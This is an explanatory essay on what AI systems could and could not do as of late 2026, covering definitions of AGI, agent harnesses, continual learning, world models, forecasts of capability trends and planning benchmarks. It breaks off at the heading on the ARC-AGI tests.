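# The limits of current AI systems: long-term planning, physical construction, and the judgement of directors and surgeons

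## What general intelligence means and where AI stands in December 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of thinking tasks, whereas a chess program or a spam filter does only one. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Researchers and companies have since defined it by several different thresholds, some far apart.

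As of December 2026, AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics and finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, works directly inside other programs. OpenAI says it can lay out a printed circuit board or draft a tax return from a wage statement (Axios, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). No AI system yet runs a large project for months on its own initiative, builds a power station, takes over a surgeon's full role or carries a company director's legal duties.

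### How developers build a model and run it as an agent

Astra and its rivals are large language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a passage of text. In practice, it is a very long list of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the network and adjust the weights to make each prediction a little better. Predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Guessing the next word of a chemistry textbook, for example, takes some knowledge of chemistry.

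Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developers adjust the model's weights to favour the attempts that scored well. This is easiest when a computer can grade the attempts, as with formal proofs or code that must pass tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, credits both stages, along with alignment work, which means training a model to act as people intend.

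Once a model is released, its weights stay the same from its first conversation to its millionth. Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, counts present systems' inability to update their knowledge once in use among the main reasons they fall short of AGI.

Anything new therefore has to reach the model as text or images in its context, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of earlier steps. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd estimated in early 2026 that this window held about a week of experience, and that models could not learn from experience beyond that limit.

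A model on its own only produces output. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program, called the harness, that runs a loop. The harness sends the model its context, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running code, opening a page or clicking a button. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the budget runs out. On a long job the context fills up, so the model writes notes to carry forward, or the harness replaces older material with a shorter version, which engineers call compaction.

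Harnesses matter a lot. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so that the player has to find out the rules and also what counts as winning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* the best score is 62.7% with a plain harness, where the model carried forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and used compaction. The weights were the same in both. Press coverage widely set the 99.9% beside the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the plain harness. The fair comparison, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, is 62.7% against 7.8%. (Still an enormous jump.)

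Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, partly because developers often do not disclose the components. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their recommendation seems right for practical purposes, and it means that any claim about what AI can do applies to a model in a particular harness.

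### Where the definitions draw the line

The most cited scheme is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which separates generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) from performance (how well it does them). At Level 1, "Emerging", a system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. At Level 2, "Competent", it matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and at Level 3, "Expert", it reaches the 90th percentile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the requirements for the top two levels as the 99th percentile for Level 4 and performance beyond every human for Level 5.

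Above Level 1, the comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers rather than all people. The rating depends on performance on *most* tasks, so a system that is superhuman at mathematics but mediocre elsewhere does not get a high rating. A system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask a person for help, but it does not have to perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues also count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it, since law and custom may keep a capable system out of use.

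They rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI, and their September 2025 revision still listed Competent AGI as not yet achieved. That rating predates every 2026 model, and it is hard to update because applying the scheme requires a standard set of tasks to count over. The AGI Society, a research body, examined the claims for Astra in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that no generally accepted test existed.

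OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that some marks of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that a system has to be in use before anyone can measure the value it creates. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney adds, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. These are fair objections to a definition of *intelligence*, but the charter is still useful for judging what AI can be left to do, because it requires autonomy and, read plainly, covers physical work. Todd interprets it to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job, and by that standard present systems clearly fall short.

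*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. Each ability counts for ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
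|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to comprehension and composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing material in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
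| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The score of zero for memory storage stands out. The tests are modest, such as recalling the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. Developers work around this gap by putting everything into a very long context. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it is expensive and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

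These scores are now out of date. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 in an agent harness would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach full marks. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its scores for a frontier model from the 2025 table. The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on tests that stop at calculus, so AI's later progress in mathematics could not raise its total. The total is also not much use alone. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, and it would work like a person with amnesia.

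Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition. It is not AGI under OpenAI's charter. Under the DeepMind levels, the question stays open until people agree on the list of tasks. Under the psychological profile, the answer depends largely on whether notes and compaction count as memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say that they don't. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels, but the foundation wrote that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games, unlike the world outside them, have fixed rules and fixed goals.

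### Uneven abilities

A single number fits these systems badly because their abilities are so uneven. Researchers call the pattern "jagged", a term that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. On OpenAI's own figures, which the AGI Society collected, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. (Different tests have different scales, so the gaps are only suggestive.)

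The unevenness also appears between tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that answers one prompt correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. The paper cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. Users can easily work with a tool that fails one time in ten if they know where it fails, but if the failures are unpredictable, they have to check everything.

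AI systems' uneven competence may come partly from training itself. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* reports a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to predict the next board in a series. Doing this properly required an intermediate skill, adding up groups of records on the current board. The network learned to do this only patchily, and the gaps explained some, but not all, of its prediction failures.

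*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that there may be no single scale of intelligence with a point marking human level. A machine can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another, and can mix insight with blunders that few people would make. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra did not fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. However, lists of such failures quickly become outdated. Todd's list, from early 2026, predates Astra and includes models losing to children at Pokémon, falling for scams while running a vending machine and failing at simple web navigation.

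### The argument that AGI has already arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI "has arrived". The AGI Society observed that neither man named a definition or a test. OpenAI has not officially called Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has dismissed the term as marketing.

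Four academics at the University of California San Diego made a better argument seven months earlier. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from how people judge each other. People credit a colleague with general intelligence because of what she says and which problems she can solve, without inspecting her brain or requiring her to be infallible or to master every field. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, sets out the three tiers of evidence they propose. The lowest is ordinary conversation. The second is expert feats, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Language models had already reached the lower two, and it would be a double standard to require the top tier only of machines.

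Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the arrival of AGI earlier. He told Musser that the first language models were already AGI, because generality and skill are separate dimensions and those models were general even though they were barely articulate.

Philosophers pushed back within hours in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI as doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismiss the tasks that involve a body as a human-centred bias, although their definition was human-centred from the start. Tim Maudlin argued that outputs alone cannot show whether a system is intelligent, because a big enough look-up table could produce the same answers with no intelligence. His argument concerns what intelligence is and has little bearing on what a system can do.

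Will Conner's objection does bear on that. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not "initiate action unprompted" and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. They reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, since the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked and would still count as intelligent. They may be right, but even if these systems are called "AGI", the tasks that an oracle cannot do remain undone.

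### What a person still supplies

"Unprompted" is ambiguous because a person can contribute to a machine's work in at least four ways: choosing the goal, breaking it into steps, correcting errors and deciding when to stop. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault in a billing program, she has chosen the goal. The agent can usually work out the steps, run the program's tests, detect that its repair has broken something else, try again, and stop when the tests pass. If she instead asks it to look after the program for a year, nobody has told it which faults matter. Some mistakes will surface only when customers complain months later, and no test will show when a rewrite is no longer worth the money.

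Breaking a goal into steps is the work machines have taken over most. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes the normal arrangement, in which a person sets the goal and the constraints and the system works out how to achieve it, just as a passenger in a driverless taxi gives the address and the car chooses the route. Correction works well where errors are immediately visible.

Astra worked out unstated goals in ARC-AGI-3, but a designer had built exactly one kind of success into each game for the player to find. Discovering a hidden goal is a narrower skill than deciding what is worth doing. Giving up on a failing project involves the same difficulty, since it requires judging what else could be done with the time.

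Definitions of general intelligence mostly don't address whether a system must act without being asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological definition does not state whether performance on request is enough, and Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale. A system could in principle score 100% on the ability profile and still do nothing until prompted.

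### Three cases that test the limits

A project lasting months, such as developing a product or replacing a large organisation's software, can be done entirely on a computer, so it isolates the problem of self-direction. It repeatedly requires all four contributions, and the system has to remember months later why it rejected an option.

Building a power station involves pouring concrete, lifting steel, dealing with ground that differs from the survey and satisfying an inspector. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to do any of this to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

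Directors and surgeons have to exercise judgement, which means choosing well when feedback is slow, unclear or absent. A board may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was wise, and even then it cannot know how the alternative would have gone. A surgeon gets some feedback within seconds but cannot repeat the operation with a different plan, and also needs trained hands. Both posts also make a named person answerable for the outcome. An AI system might be able to do the work long before any law or hospital would let it hold the post, so its absence from the post would not show whether it lacks the ability or only the permission.

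## The view that present systems lack abilities that more training will not supply

Some of the researchers who built modern AI think that present systems lack basic abilities that larger networks, more text and more graded practice will not supply. They accept that these systems have produced mathematical proofs and software, but argue that those successes don't demonstrate the missing abilities.

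Demis Hassabis described three gaps in current AI systems at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Models do not keep learning from experience after release. They can plan a short task but cannot form coherent strategies that span years, as NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reported. They are also inconsistent, and can reach gold-medal standard in mathematics but still make mistakes on elementary problems. A month earlier, he had told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needed "one or two more big breakthroughs". Fortune (2026) reported that he also listed learning from a few examples as a missing ability.

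Yet Hassabis expects AGI soon, even though he thinks current systems still lack some abilities. In January he estimated that it would take five to ten years. By October he had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress in agents, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). On 3 December he spoke at MIT as Google DeepMind's chairman, having just stepped down as chief executive, and named two remaining gaps, consistency and originality, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). He did not list continual learning or long-term planning, although the published experiments suggest that neither problem is solved.

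Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, takes the more radical view that language models are useful but cannot lead to real intelligence. He has raised a reported billion dollars for AMI, a company building an alternative (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he disagrees. He is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, and thinks the only open question is whether they will be all of it.

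### Why a model stops learning at release

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without losing earlier skills. Developers have practical reasons to prevent it. By the time a model is in wide use, it has a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers try to make it misbehave), a set of integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that all of these refer to one exact file. If the developer changes the weights, the evidence no longer describes the model in use. A single model may serve millions of people, so a lesson from one customer would reach all the others, even if it was false, private or planted.

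There is also a technical obstacle, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network does not store each fact in a separate place, so training it on new material can damage what it has already learned. Suppose a developer trains a finished model on a company's new product catalogue. At each step, the training program calculates a small change to the weights that would make the catalogue's text more probable, and applies it. The same weights also contribute to the model's French and chemistry, but the calculation includes only the catalogue and does not measure damage to those skills. After enough steps, the model's French and chemistry get worse.

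Pretraining mostly avoids the problem of models forgetting what they learned earlier, because subjects such as French and chemistry recur throughout the training data. The usual remedy, called rehearsal, imitates this by storing examples from earlier tasks, or having the model generate substitutes, and mixing them into the new training. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a system for learning from feedback in deployment, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. If that holds at the largest sizes, it counts against the hope that scale will cure forgetting.

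O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the effect in a very simple case. They invented twenty facts, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, trained a small open model on them one after another, and then asked it about the first nineteen. When they trained the model on the same statement of each fact repeatedly, it answered 1% of the questions correctly. When they used 24 varied restatements, questions and consequences for each fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model scored 91% when given the relevant fact in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient.

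How well the model remembered an old fact depended on how it was trained on later ones. After training on ten later facts in varied form, it still correctly answered between 44% and 48% of questions about the original, whichever way it had learned it. After ten repetitive ones, it correctly answered 8% or 9%. Even when the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, it typically kept about 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the original statement. Some of the forgetting is therefore a loss of access, which is more hopeful than erasure. Still, most jobs involve thousands of facts, and even with varied examples the model failed more than half of the questions about nineteen earlier ones.

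### The same job over six months

A firm that sells building supplies and has to check its suppliers' invoices might give half of them to a new clerk and half to an AI agent.

In the first week, the agent is well ahead of the clerk. It reads every contract in minutes, while the clerk is still asking where to find them. Both approve an invoice that charges twice for the same pallets, and the manager corrects them. Neither repeats the mistake, because the clerk remembers the correction and the agent adds a line to a file of notes, which its harness loads into the context the next day.

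By the third month, the clerk has seen a few thousand invoices and rarely looks up a rule. She has also begun to sense that some invoices are wrong before she can say why. For example, one supplier rounds more generously towards the end of each quarter, though she has never put this into words. The agent has four hundred notes. It can use a pattern from earlier months only if an earlier run spotted it, wrote it down and filed it where a later run would find it. Because of a February note about a disputed delivery, the agent holds all invoices from a timber merchant. The dispute ended in April, but nobody deleted the note, and the agent is still holding the invoices in June.

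By her sixth month, a clerk handles the exceptions and could train her successor. An AI agent in the same job still has the weights it had on its first day, so what it has learned is only in its notes and is lost if someone deletes them.

The firm might still prefer the agent, because its notes don't fade, the manager can read them, and fifty copies of the agent can share them the same day. Its developer may release a better model in month four that will make better use of the same notes, but the new model's extra skill will not have come from this firm's invoices. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that models in general learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and that human experts do the learning for them by collecting new data and building the next version.

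### How far the workarounds go

Notes and long contexts may be enough. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, so better memory tools can make a big difference. But those games are short, and Todd thought a context window could hold about a week of work, far less than six months. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a better system would store only what is important, as he says the brain does, and that ideally the model itself would change over time.

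*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same small open model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned three unrelated subjects in turn. In another, it had to replace facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and keep the rest. In a third, it had to predict from a company's annual report whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. The methods fall into four families, and the table gives the clearest result for each.

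| Method | What it changes | Main success | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt or a file of notes | Text only | Picked up changed facts fastest | Lost most of a gain of almost 40% in finance after moving on to biology |
| Self-distillation: training the model to stay close to its own earlier answers | Weights | Finished all three subjects no worse than it started | Its score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
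| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Took in changed facts with little damage to the others | Lost accuracy on share prices, where the reward is noisy |
| Compressing the context into a small add-on or temporary weights | Part of the model | Did little damage | Learned few new skills |

Of these tests, the share-price test comes closest to measuring something like the clerk's unwritten sense that an invoice looks wrong, because each report carries only a faint signal and the skill has to build up over many cases. The method that rewrote its own prompt produced generic advice about financial analysis, and its predictions for later years got worse. Self-distillation raised accuracy on later years from roughly chance to about 62%. This suggests that weak patterns accumulate better in a model's weights than in written instructions, but one noisy task on one small model is weak evidence.

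The same study also tested models on chains of dependent steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying the renamed label to a particular email. Notes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, but by ten steps every version's success rate was close to zero. Frontier agents manage far longer jobs, so the absolute numbers don't show what Astra can do. The trade-offs between methods are more interesting, but according to the study, they may change with larger models or with models that reason before answering.

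Another reply is to retrain models frequently, which works well for public knowledge. It would not have helped the agent with the timber merchant unless the firm had sent its records to the developer. Dupoux and colleagues make a more basic objection: real life always contains cases missing from the training set and keeps changing, so no amount of data can cover it. This seems too strong to me as a claim about present models, which can often handle a case they have never seen, as Astra did in games whose rules nobody had told it.

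Researchers are also trying to update weights after release. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that in November 2026 Jiajun Fan's team gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. The model found an internal direction that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of space, weakened it, and scored 6.6 points higher on 490 new problems. It improved without a training run, but by correcting a bad habit rather than learning a new subject. *In-Cell Learning* addresses the approval problem with updates that leave the released file unchanged, and lists one of the eight links in its argument as still open. A separate and hard question is whether an old safety review should count for a model that has since learned new things.

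### World models and long plans

A world model predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action. In the notation of Dupoux and colleagues, it is a function M(s′ | s, a), which takes the present state of the world s and an action a, and gives the probability of each next state s′. A planner uses the model to simulate sequences of actions and scores each one by the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

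Foresight is most clearly useful where mistakes are expensive. A builder who can foresee that the foundation will cover the cable route lays the cables first, instead of discovering the problem after the concrete has set. Hassabis gave Kantrowitz the example of someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. He said that present systems cannot yet make such plans and will need world models to do so.

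LeCun goes further and says that the next breakthrough will come from world models, not language models. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he argued in Seoul in October that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but badly for most of the physical world. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. The comparison slightly overstates how quickly the teenager learns, since she has already spent some seventeen years watching how objects move. LeCun's point is that she already has a world model, and the driving lessons only add to it.

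Language models may have part of one too, since it is hard to predict how a story about a dropped glass continues without some idea that glass breaks. Hassabis says the same of video generators, which produce roughly realistic liquids and collisions, and he plans to combine video and language in a single model. Dupoux and colleagues would reply that systems trained only by observation struggle to tell correlation from causation. A model trained on enough street footage will predict rain wherever people open umbrellas, but planning also requires knowing that opening an umbrella doesn't cause rain.

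Agents that write software can often do without this kind of foresight because they can run the code, see what breaks and undo the change. This may be why language models have progressed so much further in programming than LeCun's argument would suggest, and it gives little reason to expect the same progress in work that nobody can undo.

LeCun's alternative has some early results. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports that in October he and Randall Balestriero published a study in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes another project with LeCun, which addresses both continual learning and planning. Its world model adjusts itself during planning when, for example, an object weighs less than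 expected. LeCun still has to show that better pictures of the world lead to better plans over months.

### Experience, rules and originality

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, attributes the limits of current systems to where their knowledge comes from. According to Dupoux and colleagues, he and David Silver argued in 2025 that a system learning from human text, without interacting with an environment, cannot learn anything beyond what people already know. On this view, it needs to act, observe the results and learn from them.

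AI's new mathematical proofs fit Sutton's argument quite well, because reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark is a form of learning from experience, and mathematics is where models have gone furthest beyond human knowledge. His objection still holds in that this learning stops at release and depends on a reward someone can compute. Dupoux and colleagues add that learning by action often needs huge numbers of attempts. A company, for example, can't make enough acquisitions to find out which kind works.

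Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks are good at cases resembling their training examples but unreliable at applying a rule to every case. If he is right, training on more examples will change which silly mistakes the networks make without eliminating them, which would explain Hassabis's complaint about consistency. Marcus proposes combining networks with explicit symbols and rules. Hassabis is also interested in such hybrids, and cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which paired neural networks with a search procedure. An agent that uses a calculator for arithmetic is arguably already a hybrid, though it must still determine when to use the calculator.

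Originality, the newest item on Hassabis's list, is a very demanding requirement. He wants a system that could *propose* something like the Riemann hypothesis, which is different from proving it. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his "Einstein Test", which would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. When Kantrowitz suggested that this sounded more like superintelligence, Hassabis replied that individual humans have done such things. That is true, but almost no surgeon or company director could pass the test, so failing it would not keep an AI out of those jobs.

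### What should go on failing

Suppose developers trained a model with a hundred times today's computing power, but still froze its weights at release and gave it no new kind of memory. If this view is right, the model would start the invoice job better than today's agent, but would then improve very little at anything it could not record in its notes. Training it on a new subject would still damage its performance on old ones unless someone arranged for it to rehearse them. It would also still make elementary mistakes, though probably different ones, in situations unlike those it had trained on.

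If LeCun is right, a system without a world model should fail most often at plans where it cannot undo its actions or where the consequences arrive months later. Of the view's predictions, this one is most at risk from ordinary progress. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 690 steps. More training could therefore let a system complete much longer plans just by making each step more reliable, even if it never acquired the kind of world model LeCun describes.

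## The view that the limits are temporary and shrinking on a measurable trend

Ajeya Cotra, Benjamin Todd and the AI Futures Project agree that present models forget, lose track of long jobs and make silly mistakes, but they expect ordinary progress to remove most of these weaknesses within years. Cotra works at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and the AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. All three think the useful question is how fast each weakness is shrinking.

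The argument that these limits are temporary has four premises: progress follows a steady trend, the same training methods keep working as tasks get harder, AI now speeds up AI research, and AI can be improving quickly even at tasks it still does poorly.

### Why a steady trend would be enough

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. On software tasks it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and in January 2026 the best model managed about five hours. A task of 160 hours, roughly a working month, is 32 times as long. That sounds remote, but it is only five doublings away, or about three years at the old rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that a new model reached about 12 hours within weeks of her forecast for the year. (The estimate was very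 uncertain, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.)

Steady doubling also explains why AI systems can do badly on a test for years and then master it within months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect the next gain to be just as small.

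In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project treated time horizons as its best single piece of evidence, despite their flaws. By August it preferred another measure, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts instead from u, the factor by which AI speeds programmers up, and assumes that u − 1 doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, estimated that u was 2 and that u − 1 doubled every five months. He also estimated that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once u reached 20. On these estimates, u − 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings and would take about 21 months.

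The starting figure is doubtful. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. But if the true figure is 1.2, the gap is 95-fold and would take about 33 months to close, so even a large error in the starting figure delays the result by only a year. The forecast depends much more on whether the doubling time stays at five months.

### The other premises

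Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models reason for longer before they answer, and better harnesses. In March 2025 he argued that all of these would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), he also argues that there is no sharp line between tasks a computer can check and tasks it can't. As tasks become harder to check, he says, grading becomes slower and noisier, so training takes longer but still works. The share-price experiment described earlier suggests it could take much longer, since reinforcement learning made a small model worse when its reward was noisy.

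AI agents may be able to complete long projects without equally long time horizons. Cotra observes that nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but teams routinely split a year's work into pieces that take a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers, dividing up a project and keeping records, while others did the pieces. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project also rely on an overall sense of it that tickets and documents don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might take two months. Still, agents are cheap to run and don't tire of the work, so they can write far more documentation than any human team would.

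There is new evidence that AI speeds up AI research. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and have moved their forecasts for an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers to 2027. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

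This is in slight tension with the claim of a steady trend. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at under 4%. The surprise favours their view, but a model that can be so wrong about a three-month period can't give precise forecasts for the next three years.

Todd's remaining premise is that people can mistake a lag for a lasting limit. Suppose AI's skill at legal strategy is two years behind its skill at programming but improving at the same rate. A lawyer who tries it will find it poor, and may wrongly conclude that it will stay poor. Todd thinks most hard-to-check skills lag in this way, though he allows that a few, such as creative writing, may be improving more slowly than average.

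The argument from the trend works less well for learning after release. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, so there is no rate of improvement to extrapolate. Todd can answer that notes and compaction have improved a great deal, and Astra's games support him, but that is a trend in workarounds rather than in memory storage itself.

### Planning puzzles

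In 2022 Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning problems that includes Blocksworld, where the player moves labelled blocks one at a time until the stacks match a target. Early models solved very few of these problems, and GPT-4 solved about a third a year later. The researchers also made a version that replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words. The logic was unchanged, so a system that was really planning should have done equally well, but GPT-4 almost always failed.

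OpenAI then trained a model, o1, to reason at length before answering. In September 2024 Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that a preview of it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of problems that needed plans of 20 to 40 steps, so the difficulty had moved from short plans to longer ones.

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on longer plans, using four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs between three pegs and needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Above a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, and they began to reason less as the puzzles got harder, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method did not help much.

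Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with an AI model and later described as a joke containing mistakes. Two of its criticisms were still serious. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles required such long lists of moves that a model could run out of space. Models did far better when asked for a short program that would print the moves. These flaws don't explain every failure, because the models also failed on solvable puzzles that were well within their limits.

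Much of the collapse may come from small errors adding up. Solving the puzzle with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will finish about once in 30,000 attempts. At 99.99%, it finishes about 90% of the time. By November 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a conventional planning program. GPT-5 still did worse when the problems were disguised, but its performance fell less than that of earlier models.

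### The ARC-AGI tests

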